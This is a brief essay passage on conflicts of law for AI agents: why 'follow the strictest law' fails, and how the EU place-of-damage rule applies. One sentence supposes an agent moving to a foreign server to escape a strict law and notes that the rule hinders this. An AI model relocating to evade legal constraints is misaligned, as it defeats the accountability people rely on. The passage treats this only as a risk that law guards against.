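Following the strictest law everywhere works for many prohibitions, but it would give an agent a duty to rescue people in every country because a few countries impose one. It is also sometimes impossible because laws conflict. For example, an American court may order a company to produce records that European data protection law restricts it from sending.

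When courts in the European Union decide which country's law governs an accident or other civil wrong, they generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. Britain kept that rule after leaving. The rule makes it harder for an agent to escape a strict law by moving to a server abroad. But the agent has to predict where the damage will occur, which a court can establish afterwards, and a single change to widely used software may do damage in forty countries at once.
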